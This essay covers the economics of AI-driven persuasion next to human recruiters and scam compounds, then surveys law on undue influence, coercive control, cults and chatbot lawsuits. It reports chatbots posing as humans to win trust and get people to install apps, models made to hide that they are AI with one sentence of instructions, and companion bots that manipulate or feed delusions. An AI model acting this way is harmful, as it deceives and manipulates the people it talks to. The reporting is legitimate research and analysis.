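AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word. In November 2026 OpenAI's mid-priced model, GPT-6.2 Sol, cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) gives the same prices for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Suppose someone sends a chatbot 30 messages of 100 tokens in an hour and gets 30 replies of 300 tokens. The chatbot re-reads the whole conversation before each reply, so it reads 177,000 tokens for 35 cents and writes 9,000 for 9 cents, a total of about 44 cents for the hour.

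Suppose that persuading someone to join a sect takes 40 hours and that a human recruiter's time is worth $15 an hour. The other two numbers can come from the Unification Church's London workshops, where 10 percent of guests joined and 40 percent of those were still members two years later.

| | Human recruiter | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $15 | $0.44 |
| Cost per person approached (40 hours) | $600 | $17.60 |
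| Lasting converts per thousand people | 40 | 40 |
| Cost per lasting convert | $15,000 | $440 |

Church records allow a realistic estimate of the recruiter's cost. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints reported about 309,000 convert baptisms and 74,000 full-time missionaries for 2024, or about four baptisms per missionary. If missionaries work 60 hours a week, each baptism takes about 750 hours, worth $11,000 at the same wage. Some converts later drift away.

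The chatbot would probably convert fewer people than the recruiter, but an hour with it costs about a thirty-fourth as much, so each lasting convert would cost less unless its success rate fell below 1.2 per thousand people. No study seems to have measured its real success rate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI beat canvassers whom the researchers paid £140 an hour, but only at changing opinions on policy, and most of the change faded.

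The 44 cents could be too high or too low. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens for text the model has recently read, which would bring the hour down to about 13 cents. Smaller models cost much less, and their prices have been falling quickly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent about five weeks after announcing it (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*), so the same hour would cost about 2 cents. The hour could cost more with models that reason at length before they reply, because companies charge for that text too.

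The table assumes that the chatbot starts each hour with no memory of earlier conversations. If it re-read all its previous conversations with the woman before each reply, the 40 hours would cost about $580 at full price, nearly as much as the recruiter. Keeping long-term persuasion cheap therefore requires working from summaries or relying on the discount for repeated text.

### Scam compounds

Criminals already run long, one-to-one persuasion as an industry. In a "romance-baiting" scam, someone befriends a stranger by text message for weeks, then talks him into investing in a fake cryptocurrency platform. Many of the people who write the messages are victims of trafficking, held in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) and mapped one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff. Of these,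 87 percent found the targets and won their trust, working from scripts. Early on, they dropped anyone who seemed poor or skeptical, because building trust took so much time. Senior staff took over when it was time to get the money.

All 34 insiders interviewed after mid-2024 said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish and translate messages and draft replies. None described a scam that ran without people. They said the main obstacle to full automation was that trafficked labor still cost less than paying for a model by the token.

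This is plausible for that period. A worker who costs $3 an hour and pastes in a reply every 30 seconds costs 2.5 cents per reply. A chatbot at 44 cents an hour costs 1.5 cents per reply, and the better models were more expensive in 2024 than they are now. With the discount for repeated text, a chatbot reply now costs under half a cent. Software also needs no guards or dormitories, and police can't raid it as they can a compound.

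Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the trust-building. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent and the human 18 percent, a difference of about six people. The volunteers also trusted the AI more, and one called it "a very good listener". The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers would probably have done better. The two partners also recommended different apps, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the AI kept up a friendly relationship for a week and then got people to do what it asked, which is closer to recruitment than a nine-minute argument about policy.

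### Two predictions from 2021

Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organization METR, argued in 2021 that persuasion was limited mainly by how much personal time a persuader could spend with each person. She thought friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than the media do, though she found little data on this. If so, an AI that people spent a lot of time with as a companion, tutor or assistant could change many people's opinions without superhuman powers of persuasion. Barnes doubted that short conversations could do the same, because people who were easily manipulated by untrustworthy strangers would not have fared well in human evolution.

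Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that she was concentrating on the more exotic possibilities. He worried more about ordinary censorship and propaganda becoming cheaper. In his scenario, by 2026 the cost of censorship would fall a hundredfold, so that one censor with AI assistants could do the work of hundreds or thousands, and propaganda would become twice as effective.

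Kokotajlo's figure for censorship looks about right. A reviewer who earns $5 an hour and reads a post every ten seconds costs about 1.4 cents per post. GPT-6 Luna could read the same post, along with a page of instructions, for less than a hundredth of a cent. People still have to write the rules and deal with mistakes, and a careless system would delete many posts that the government didn't mind. There is no comparable evidence that propaganda has become twice as effective.

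Labor also remained part of the cost of AI propaganda. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, cited reports that Russian propagandists earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour, and estimated that their posts cost 44 cents each on average. Assuming that a person checked everything a model wrote, he found that the model would save money even if only about a quarter of its posts were usable. A very reliable model could cut the cost of writing posts by up to 70 percent, and most of the remaining cost would be the checker's wages.

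Barnes's claim is harder to test. The scam experiment fits it, and so do the strong attachments that some people form to chatbots. But if time were the main limit, programs with plenty of time should have made many converts. Chinese universities had months with each student and East Germany had forty years, yet full converts seem to have been a minority in both. A shortage of labor explains why few organizations tried intensive persuasion, but not why those that tried it often failed.

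### Attention costs more than conversation

A chatbot with a success rate of 1.2 per thousand would need to talk to about 34,000 people to gain 40 lasting converts, and each person would have to spend 40 hours talking to it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to get people to talk to a persuasive chatbot by placing ads on Meta's platforms that invited them to chat about a political issue. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents for the model. When the researchers offered a dollar for taking part, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad wrote at least two messages.

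The researchers concluded that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison depends almost entirely on their assumption that an advertisement would keep only 1 percent of its experimental effect in real life, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1 percent figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked about advertisements, and the median was 14 percent. With the median estimate, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

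The same problem affects the sect example. If finding each person willing to spend 40 hours costs $200 for both the recruiter and the chatbot, the cost per lasting convert rises to $20,000 for the recruiter and $5,440 for the chatbot. The chatbot is then cheaper only if it converts at least 11 people per thousand, up from 1.2.

Companies that already have users don't face this cost. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week for their own reasons, so the companies that run them could steer these people without buying advertisements. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build these models could therefore gain power, because they decide which positions a model will argue for. This could happen even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

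Rivals can buy the same tools, so if two parties both use chatbots to win over the same voters, much of their effort may cancel out. Cheap persuasion might even help small charities and activists who can't afford canvassers. The advantage is largest for someone who can keep rivals from using the tools, such as a government that licenses every chatbot in the country.

### What the persuaders themselves believed

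The labor of indoctrination also affected the people who did it. In 1954 the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King reported an experiment in which students gave talks defending positions they had been assigned. On two of the three topics, the speakers came to agree with the position more than their listeners did. A study group member who argued with a doubter every evening was probably persuading himself too. Sending a young member out to recruit may strengthen his own faith even if he recruits nobody, and a sect that gave this job to software would lose that benefit.

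The number of persuaders also conveyed information. Someone whose neighbors all denounced a landlord could see that the new government had support, or at least that nobody dared to oppose it. A million chatbots saying the same thing show only that somebody paid for them. Software can imitate the effect online by posing as people, but not at a village meeting.

### Officials who refuse

People who carry out indoctrination can refuse to do it, do it badly or tell others about it. By the 1940s, according to Schein, local Chinese Communist Party cadres who had been working far from headquarters had developed unorthodox ideas. The Party responded by putting all its members and cadres through self-criticism, under threat of expulsion. In May 1989, journalists from Party newspapers joined the protests in Beijing, some behind a banner reading "Don't force us to lie".

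Wang Yongzhi, a county Party chief in Xinjiang, also disobeyed, releasing more than 7,000 detainees without permission, according to leaked Party documents that the *New York Times* published in 2019. The Party prosecuted him, and in 2017 it opened more than 12,000 investigations into members in Xinjiang over their conduct in the campaign against separatism. Someone in the Chinese political establishment leaked these documents too. Much of what outsiders know about the camps comes from people inside the system or from files they passed on.

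This check is weak, since most officials followed orders and the camps filled. But a ruler who relies on a million officials has to keep them loyal, or at least afraid, and must expect some of them to talk about what they are doing. If software did the persuading, he could rely on far fewer. Barnes noted that AI tutors might indoctrinate pupils slightly better than schools do, partly because there would be no dissenting teachers.

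AI models sometimes refuse as well, but their refusals are easier to overcome than a person's. Gressel and colleagues needed only one sentence of instructions to get Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o to hide that they were AI. A government that trains its own model can remove any objections the model has.

Such a government would still depend on the engineers who run the model. They would be few enough to watch closely and pay well, but a single engineer could change what the system tells everybody.

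## Legal tests for undue influence without physical force

If intensive persuasion becomes cheap, more people will regret decisions that a person or an AI talked them into, and some of them will sue. Judges have heard such complaints for centuries. Like Lifton and Schein, they can't observe a person's mind directly, so their tests rely mostly on things a witness can describe, such as whom the person trusted, what she gave away and what she risked by refusing.

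### Gifts, contracts and wills

A court can undo a decision for undue influence if someone abused a position of power or trust to obtain it. The classic English case about a religious group is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Mary Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood and in 1871 took vows of poverty, chastity and obedience. The sisterhood's rules forbade sisters to ask an outsider's advice without permission from the superior, Miss Skinner. Allcard gave Skinner about £7,000 over the next few years. She left in 1879, and in 1885 she sued for the part that remained, £1,671 in railway stock.

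Nobody had threatened or deceived Allcard, and Skinner had spent the money on the poor. The Court of Appeal still thought that Allcard could have recovered what was left if she had asked promptly, because she had been under Skinner's authority and cut off from independent advice. Two of the three judges found that she had waited too long, so she lost. Lord Justice Cotton said that in such cases the court steps in on grounds of public policy, whether or not the recipient has done anything wrong.

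In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restated the test for undue influence in cases about wives who had put up the family home as security for their husbands' debts. Someone who wants to undo a transaction usually has to show that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, and that the transaction calls for an explanation, as giving away a house does but giving a birthday present doesn't. The other side then has to show that she decided freely. Judges presume this trust between doctor and patient or solicitor and client, but not between husband and wife. Independent advice helps show that a decision was free but doesn't prove it, because a person can understand what she is signing and still be under someone's influence.

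English courts overturn a will for undue influence only if the challenger proves coercion, because people naturally leave money to those they love and trust. In *Hall v Hall* (1868), the judge told the jury that persuasion is lawful but pressure is unlawful if it overpowers a person's will without convincing his judgment. This rule protects people who comply without being convinced, but not those who come to believe what they were told. If a son spends ten years turning his mother against his sister without lying, the mother's will is probably still valid. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended letting courts infer undue influence from suspicious circumstances.

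American courts have paid more attention to method. In 1964 police in California arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, for homosexual activity, which was then a crime. He had gone forty hours without sleep when his superintendent and principal came to his apartment and told him to resign at once or face publicity, and he signed. In 1966 an appeals court let his suit to undo the resignation go ahead and listed seven signs of "over-persuasion", including an unusual time or place, a demand to finish immediately, several persuaders against one person, and a claim that there is no time to consult anyone. A seminar that asks attendees for payment at midnight on its third day would show most of these signs.

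Since 2014 a California statute, written mainly to protect old people's money, has defined undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and leads to an unfair result. A court has to consider four factors:

- how vulnerable the person was, for example because of illness, isolation or dependency
- what authority the influencer appeared to have, for example as a relative, carer or spiritual adviser
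- what tactics he used, such as controlling her sleep, medication, visitors or information, or using affection
- how unfair the outcome was, which is not enough by itself

The list resembles Biderman's but adds affection. These rules all deal with transactions, so a court can return a house or cancel a contract, but it has no transaction to undo for someone who gave a group ten years and no money.

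### Molko and Fishman

David Molko had just finished law school when two members of the Unification Church approached him in San Francisco in 1979. They denied any religious connection. By the time he learned who they were, he had been through weeks of workshops. He joined and gave the church $6,000. After deprogrammers took him away and persuaded him to leave, he and another former member, Tracy Leal, sued.

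In *Molko v Holy Spirit Association* (1988), two former members of the Unification Church sued it for fraud. Fraud normally requires that the victim relied on a lie, and the church argued that both had known the truth before they formally joined. They replied that by then the workshops had already impaired their judgment. The California Supreme Court held that a jury should decide, and that freedom of religion did not protect a church that lied to strangers in order to expose them to coercive persuasion without their knowledge. But it rejected their claims of false imprisonment, because it regarded members' warnings that their families would be damned if they left as protected religious speech. The parties later settled, so no jury weighed the evidence.

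Part of the case rested on testimony from Margaret Singer, the psychologist whose task force report the APA had rejected in 1987. *United States v Fishman* (1990) largely ended that kind of testimony in federal courts. Steven Fishman, who faced mail fraud charges, argued that the Church of Scientology's influence had made him legally insane. A federal judge in California refused to let Singer or the sociologist Richard Ofshe testify about thought reform. Introvigne, a longtime campaigner against brainwashing theory, accurately quotes the judge as saying that their theories about cults were "not sufficiently established" for federal courts.

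The ruling was narrower than Introvigne suggests when he presents it as proof that the theories are unscientific. At the time, federal courts in California admitted a theory only if scientists in the field generally accepted it, and the judge found that they did not accept the extension of thought reform from prisoners to religious groups that use no force. He also called both witnesses respected members of their fields. The APA had taken no position on Singer's theory, although National Law Review's *When Persuasion Becomes a Crime* (2026), an opinion article that sides with the defense in a later case, quotes the judge as saying that the APA had rejected it. Other judges did not have to follow *Fishman*, but many were just as reluctant to let jurors hear about brainwashing.

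### Forced labor after Kozminski

Criminal law used to define force more narrowly. Two men with intellectual disabilities worked on the Kozminski family's dairy farm in Michigan, often for seventeen hours a day and eventually without pay. The Kozminskis isolated them, fed and housed them badly, and told them not to leave. In *United States v Kozminski* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that involuntary servitude requires physical force, legal coercion, or the threat of either. Jurors could consider the men's disabilities when deciding whether a threat would have worked on them, but psychological pressure alone was not enough. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor feared that a broader rule would let prosecutors and juries decide which kinds of influence deserved punishment.

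Congress changed this in 2000 by making it a crime, called forced labor, to knowingly obtain work through threats of "serious harm" or through a scheme meant to make a person fear it. In 2008 it defined serious harm to include psychological, financial and reputational harm. The harm must be bad enough to compel a reasonable person of the same background, in the same circumstances, to keep working. According to National Law Review, this definition allowed psychological theories that Congress had not intended in 2000. But in its findings for the 2000 law, Congress criticized *Kozminski* for leaving out nonviolent coercion that could have the same effect. The official report on the bill gave the example of a victim who fears banishment or bankruptcy for her family.

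A threat to end a friendship is harder to classify as coercion. Marc and Claire Headley, who had worked for many years in Scientology's full-time religious order, sued the church for forced labor and lost in a federal appeals court in 2012. The judges found that the Headleys had many chances to leave. The church had warned them that people who left would lose contact with friends and relatives who stayed, but its members were entitled to choose whom they spoke to. On this view, the consequences of leaving can be severe without amounting to coercion.

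### NXIVM and OneTaste

In 2019 a Brooklyn jury convicted Keith Raniere, the leader of NXIVM, on all seven counts, including sex trafficking and forced labor conspiracy. Prosecutors did not need a theory of mind control, because the women in his secret group DOS feared that it would release their compromising "collateral" if they disobeyed. This is close to ordinary blackmail, and it fits the definition of reputational harm. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, affirmed the conviction and the 120-year sentence in 2022.

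Raniere is still appealing, and he accuses the government of planting child pornography on a hard drive, according to Bloomberg Law's *NXIVM Leader Raniere's Sex-Trafficking Convictions Affirmed Anew* (2025). In October 2025 the Second Circuit denied his third request for a new trial because he had identified no newly discovered evidence. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), his lawyers, Sullivan and Blum, ask the Supreme Court to take up the allegation of planted evidence, and there seems to be no reported decision yet. None of this challenges the idea that holding someone's secrets over her is coercion.

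The case of OneTaste, a sexual wellness company founded in San Francisco in 2004, is a much harder test of the law. It sold courses in "orgasmic meditation", in which one person strokes a woman's genitals for 15 minutes, and many devoted customers lived together and worked for the company. In June 2025 a Brooklyn jury convicted its founder, Nicole Daedone, and its former head of sales, Rachel Cherwitz, of conspiracy to commit forced labor. In March 2026 the judge sentenced Daedone to nine years in prison and Cherwitz to six and a half, and awarded seven victims about $888,000.

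Critics say that the two women were imprisoned for persuasion alone. Reason's *Beyond Orgasm* (2026) quotes CAP LC, a European religious freedom group, as saying that the conviction was "based solely on psychological influence, without evidence of threats, violence, or physical coercion". Introvigne calls it the first federal conviction of its kind. The US Attorney's Office describes the evidence very differently. Its press release, *Onetaste Founder Nicole Daedone Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison*, lists debts that members ran up to pay for courses, constant surveillance in communal homes, lack of sleep and sexual abuse. It also says that several witnesses testified to sexual acts with clients and investors under threat of demotion, ostracism, and financial and spiritual ruin.

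The press release is also partisan, but the trial judge refused to acquit the two women after the verdict and called the evidence against them abundant, as Salvatore (2025) reports in *OneTaste Execs Lose Acquittal Bid In Forced Labor Case*. So the claim that there was no evidence of threats looks wrong. A better question is whether the threats were serious enough for a criminal conviction. A prosecutor suggested to the jury that serious harm could mean losing "your job or your friends or your family or your belief system". The court in the Headleys' case had treated some of these losses as legitimate consequences of leaving.

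According to National Law Review, all nine women who testified for the prosecution had left on their own. One said she had been both happy and brainwashed, explaining that "the happiness is part of the brainwashing". If jurors accept this, neither misery nor happiness can count in the defendants' favor. Zablocki's theory had the same weakness when it explained away everyone who left. The article also criticizes the judge for excluding former participants as defense witnesses unless they had been with the government's witnesses "24/7". If that is accurate, it seems a strong ground for appeal, because other members were the obvious people to ask whether anyone felt free to refuse.

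Another of the article's objections is weaker. It quotes a prosecutor telling jurors that the trial was not about whether the women had actually suffered serious harm. The charge was conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime, so prosecutors didn't have to prove that the plan worked.

The article also argues that brainwashing theory returned to court without passing the test it failed in *Fishman*. No expert testified about it, but witnesses and prosecutors used its vocabulary. By then Steven Hassan, a former Unification Church member who counsels people leaving sects, had spent years teaching federal agencies his BITE model of behavior, information, thought and emotion control. Lay witnesses in any trial may describe what happened to them, but nobody tests any psychological explanation they offer jurors.

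The two women have appealed to the Second Circuit, which does not seem to have ruled. If it upholds the verdict because of the debts and threats, the case will have little bearing on persuasion by itself. A ruling that teachings alone can amount to coercion would affect monasteries and political parties too.

### Coercive control beyond the home

In England and Wales, coercive control has been a crime since 2015, with a maximum sentence of five years. The prosecution has to prove that the accused repeatedly or continuously behaved in a controlling or coercive way, that this had a serious effect on the victim, and that the accused knew or ought to have known it would. An effect is serious if the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or suffered alarm or distress that substantially disrupted their daily life. In 2018 Jordan Worth became the first woman convicted of the offense.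 She had decided what her boyfriend wore, cut him off from his family, taken over his Facebook account and badly injured him. Scotland's 2018 law requires proof that a reasonable person would expect the behavior to cause harm, but not that the victim was actually harmed.

These laws apply to people with a close personal connection, such as partners, former partners and relatives, so they usually don't cover sect leaders. In Australia, New South Wales made coercive control of a current or former partner a crime in July 2024, but only if the accused intended to coerce or control. Queensland's offense, in force since May 2025, also covers relatives and unpaid carers.

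A parliamentary committee in the Australian state of Victoria wants the law to cover coercion by groups. After receiving 291 submissions, it tabled a report on July 29, 2026 with 39 recommendations (Parliament of Victoria, *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults*, 2026). One is that the government ask the state's Law Reform Commission how to criminalize "group-based coercion" and then introduce a bill (Gladman, *RSA welcomes recommendations from parliamentary inquiry into coercive control in cults*, 2026). Gladman's organization, the Rationalist Society of Australia, campaigned for this. The government has six months to respond, but a state election falls within that time, so the response may be left to the next government.

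The committee says it is concerned with behavior, not belief, and its report avoids defining a cult. Bitter Winter, the magazine that publishes Introvigne, considers the committee's term "coercive high-control groups" no better founded than the word it replaced. Critics who think the whole concept is pseudoscience were bound to object to the report, but any bill will also face the practical difficulty of deciding whom to charge. In a marriage it is clear who is doing the controlling, but in a study group ten people may each spend an evening criticizing an eleventh while also being afraid of one another. A prosecutor could charge the leader, but in some groups most of the pressure comes from people who are themselves under pressure.

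### France, Italy and Japan

France has gone further than Britain and Australia. A 2001 law made it a crime to exploit a person in a state of "psychological subjection", caused by serious or repeated pressure or by techniques likely to alter their judgment, if this leads them to do something seriously harmful to themselves. In 2004, Arnaud Mussy, who led a small apocalyptic group in Nantes, became the first person convicted under the law. One member of his group had killed himself. A second law, of May 2024, made it a crime to put or keep someone in that state if their health seriously deteriorates or they act to their own serious harm, even if the accused does not otherwise exploit the subjection. The maximum sentence rises from three years to five if the accused uses the internet or another digital medium.

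Italy had a broader offense and abolished it. Its 1930 criminal code punished *plagio*, reducing another person to "a total state of subjection", with five to fifteen years in prison. The best-known defendant was Aldo Braibanti, a writer convicted in 1968 because of his relationship with a younger man, whose father had reported Braibanti. In 1981 the Constitutional Court struck down the offense because it was not defined precisely enough for a court to verify that it had happened, as the constitution requires. The judges also doubted that anyone could tell such subjection apart from ordinary influence, for example between lovers or between a priest and a believer. Introvigne describes the ruling differently, writing that the court found the offense incompatible with scientific knowledge and religious liberty. The court's objection to the imprecise definition applies with some force to the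 French law too, although that law also requires serious harm that a court can check.

After former prime minister Shinzo Abe was shot dead in July 2022 by a man who resented Abe's alleged links with the Unification Church, Japan's education ministry asked a court to dissolve the church as a legal entity. Courts had dissolved religious corporations before, including Aum Shinrikyo, but in those cases leaders had committed crimes. The case against the Unification Church relied on torts, which are civil wrongs for which victims can claim damages. JURIST's *Japan district court orders disbandment of controversial Unification Church* (2025) reports that the Tokyo District Court ordered the dissolution in March 2025, finding that the church's ways of soliciting donations met the standard for a tort. An appeals court upheld the order in March 2026, and liquidation began.

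The church took the case to the Supreme Court. Jiji Press' *Unification Church Appeals Dissolution Order to Top Court* (2026) expected it to argue that torts are not the "violation of laws" that the statute requires. It lost on June 22, 2026, and the order is now final. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church* (2026), all four justices who took part found that the church had hurt many people financially and psychologically over a long period. They concluded that only dissolution would be effective because the church could otherwise go on soliciting donations. Its lawyer had complained, in Sekai Nippo's *Inference-based rulings of unlawfulness disregard human rights* (2026), that the appeals court relied on inference instead of evidence. (The newspaper has long had ties to the church.)

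Introvigne connects the outcome to a vague new concept of "spiritual abuse", but the Supreme Court's reasons are mostly about donations, which are much easier to prove than a state of mind. The church has lost its status as a religious corporation and the assets that went with it, but its members may still meet and worship. Introvigne's argument is stronger when he cites the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against Russia in 2010 for dissolving the Jehovah's Witnesses in Moscow and noted that "mind control" has no generally accepted scientific definition. He also cites South Korea, where a bill to let the authorities dissolve religious groups quickly was pending in July 2026.

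### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act contains the first major legal test of influence written for machines. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if several other conditions are also met:

- The aim or the effect of the technique is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
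- It makes them take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The maximum fine for breaking either ban is 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

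Most of the AI systems in the studies described earlier would not meet these conditions. The companion apps that plead with departing users are openly manipulative, but an extra minute and a half of chatting is hardly significant harm. Teng's chatbot hid its purpose, but it changed participants' ratings of imaginary scenarios, not their decisions. Someone who stops taking his medication because a chatbot says he is a prophet has clearly been harmed, but the company did not set out to tell him that, so the "purposefully" condition may not be met.

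Under the act's preamble, a company need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also accept that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. On that reading, the ban could cover a chatbot that learned flattery from users' ratings, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. No regulator is known to have fined a company under the ban, so its thresholds remain untested.

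### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

American families have sued AI companies mainly for negligence and defective products, claims that don't require an intention to influence anyone. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to a chatbot that played a romantic partner. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The companies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but Conway was not prepared to treat them as speech at that stage. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no higher court will review the ruling.

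The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than a hundred times. Seven more suits followed in November. One plaintiff is Allan Brooks, the Canadian who believed he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. His case is the closest to the older ones because the injury he claims is largely a false belief and the harm it caused him. These cases were still at an early stage at the beginning of 2026. The Gavalas family's suit against Google came later.

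Under product liability law, jurors decide whether the company could have built the chatbot more safely, for instance by making it end certain conversations. That question is easier to answer than whether the user's will was free, and the chat logs are a complete record of what the chatbot told the user, which nobody had for OneTaste or the Unification Church. But product liability law was designed for injuries. If the chatbot has only changed a user's personality, friends and convictions, the user has probably suffered no damage that a jury could value in money.

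### Who holds the position of trust

The older tests assume that somebody wanted something from the victim. With a chatbot, there may be no such person, and the laws differ in how much this matters.

| Law | State of mind required | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Undue influence over gifts (England) | None, if there was trust and the gift is hard to explain | A gift |
| Forced labor (US) | Knowledge | Work done to avoid serious harm |
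| Coercive control (England and Wales) | Knew or ought to have known the effect | Fear of violence, or serious distress |
| Psychological subjection (France) | Intent | Damage to health, or seriously harmful conduct |
| Manipulative AI (EU) | No intent to harm | A decision likely to cause significant harm |

The criminal laws in the middle of the table don't fit a chatbot well, because software cannot have a guilty mind and its makers usually don't know what it is telling a particular user. They would fit a person who uses a chatbot as a tool, such as a sect leader who instructs it to respond more coldly whenever a member mentions leaving.

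The rule in *Allcard* fits better. Skinner meant no harm either, and it was enough that Allcard trusted her and gave her a great deal. But Allcard trusted the same person who received her money. A chatbot user trusts a character that can't own anything, while the company that receives his subscription may never have read his messages. The subscription is also too small to need explaining. If the chatbot persuaded him to give his house to the company, a court could probably undo the gift. But the rule does little for a lonely man who pays $20 a month and stops seeing his brother, because he has made no large gift for a court to undo.

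Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that online companies should owe their users duties of care and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do, because users have to trust these companies with their secrets. A chatbot that listens to someone's marital problems every night is far more like a therapist than the search engines and social networks he had in mind are. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company that earns money by holding its users' attention can't be loyal to them as a doctor is to a patient. They were writing about advertising, but a company that earns more when users stay longer has the same conflict. Their objection is a reason to restrict that way of making money, but it doesn't show that the duty would be wrong.

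Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed or used an AI system may not argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs still have to prove their case, including that the conversations caused the harm.

*Etridge* may offer the closest precedent for a company that does not intend to influence anyone. The banks had put no pressure on the wives, but they profited from loans that the wives might have guaranteed under pressure from their husbands. The House of Lords held that a bank that knows a wife is guaranteeing her husband's debts must take reasonable steps to make sure she understands what she is doing. Normally a solicitor had to explain the risks to her face to face, without her husband present.

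OpenAI has similar general knowledge about its users. In October 2025 it estimated that in a given week 0.07 percent of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. If a court applied the reasoning in *Etridge*, the company would have to act without proof that it had harmed any particular user. The equivalent of the solicitor would be a person who talks to the user without the chatbot, and no company could provide that for a million users every week.

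## Leaving and recovering

A court can return a house that someone gave away under another person's influence, but it can't restore the person's earlier beliefs, which may come back on their own, with help, or not at all.

### Released prisoners, years later

Lifton followed up on his Western subjects three or four years after their release from China, visiting some at home and getting news of others. He judged that only one of the 25 was a lasting convert. Most had become more critical of Communism than before their arrest.

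The people Lifton studied still felt guilt and fear after they had stopped believing the doctrine. A Dutch priest he calls Father Vechten could not forgive himself for what he had confessed, because nobody had tortured him. He lectured constantly, bought a motorbike against his family's advice, and soon had a crash that put him in hospital for two years. Lifton thought that guilt had helped to cause the crash, though this can't be checked. Vechten felt better after a senior churchman told him that the priests who had been tortured were no braver than he was. Vechten also said that without the warm welcome at home he would have been "a broken man". Mr. Kallmann, a German merchant, held sessions of criticism and self-criticism with his own children to teach them democracy, and the sessions ended when the children had too much homework to attend.

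Schein described several returnees who neither recanted nor wavered. They had built their new outlook on moral principles that Communism shares with other creeds, so they could keep living by it in the United States. He also expected a change to last longer if people at home supported it.

Father Simon, a Jesuit and Lifton's one convert, doesn't easily fit the idea that support at home determines whether beliefs last after indoctrination. He kept his Communist sympathies although all his colleagues opposed them, and Lifton thought their unanimity gave him something to defy. Support at home better explains why most people went back to their old views than why a few didn't. It also fits the East Germans, who lived among people with the same expectations of the state and kept those expectations long after 1990.

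Fear of how they will be received at home can stop people from leaving. Schein's *Roles—Not Rules—for the POW* (1963) describes how captors told prisoners who had cooperated that their own country would treat them as criminals, so they might as well stay. He wanted the United States to announce in advance that it expected some prisoners to sign petitions and would not consider them disloyal.

### Deprogramming and exit counseling

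Most people who leave a sect walk out on their own. Parents who did not want to wait for that could hire a deprogrammer. Ted Patrick, who had no training in psychology, started the practice in California in 1971. He and his helpers seized members, many of them adults, held them in a house or motel room, and argued with them for days, often with former members joining in. This put one tired, isolated person in front of a unanimous group, much as the Peking cells did, though for days instead of years.

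In 1984 Langone, a critic of cults, asked parents about 62 deprogrammings and reported that 63 percent had succeeded. The sociologist David Bromley, who was far more skeptical of brainwashing theory, found a similar rate in the Unification Church's own records of about 400 attempts on its members. It's reassuring that researchers with opposite leanings agreed, but neither had a comparison group. About 60 percent of the London recruits whom Barker tracked left within two years anyway, so deprogramming may often have only made people leave sooner. But the recruits whose parents hired deprogrammers may have been less likely than average to leave on their own, in which case deprogramming achieved more than this comparison suggests.

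The method was usually illegal, and a court sentenced Patrick to a year in prison in 1980 over the abduction of a waitress. In 1991 deprogrammers held Jason Scott, an 18-year-old member of a Pentecostal church in Washington state, for five days in a beach house. He pretended to be convinced and escaped when they took him out to dinner. Like the Chinese, his captors could not tell whether a captive had changed his mind or was only cooperating. A jury awarded Scott nearly $5 million, which bankrupted the Cult Awareness Network, which had put his mother in touch with the deprogrammers. In Japan, relatives of Toru Goto, a Unification Church member, confined him in apartments for more than twelve years to make him renounce his faith. He never did, and the courts later awarded him damages.

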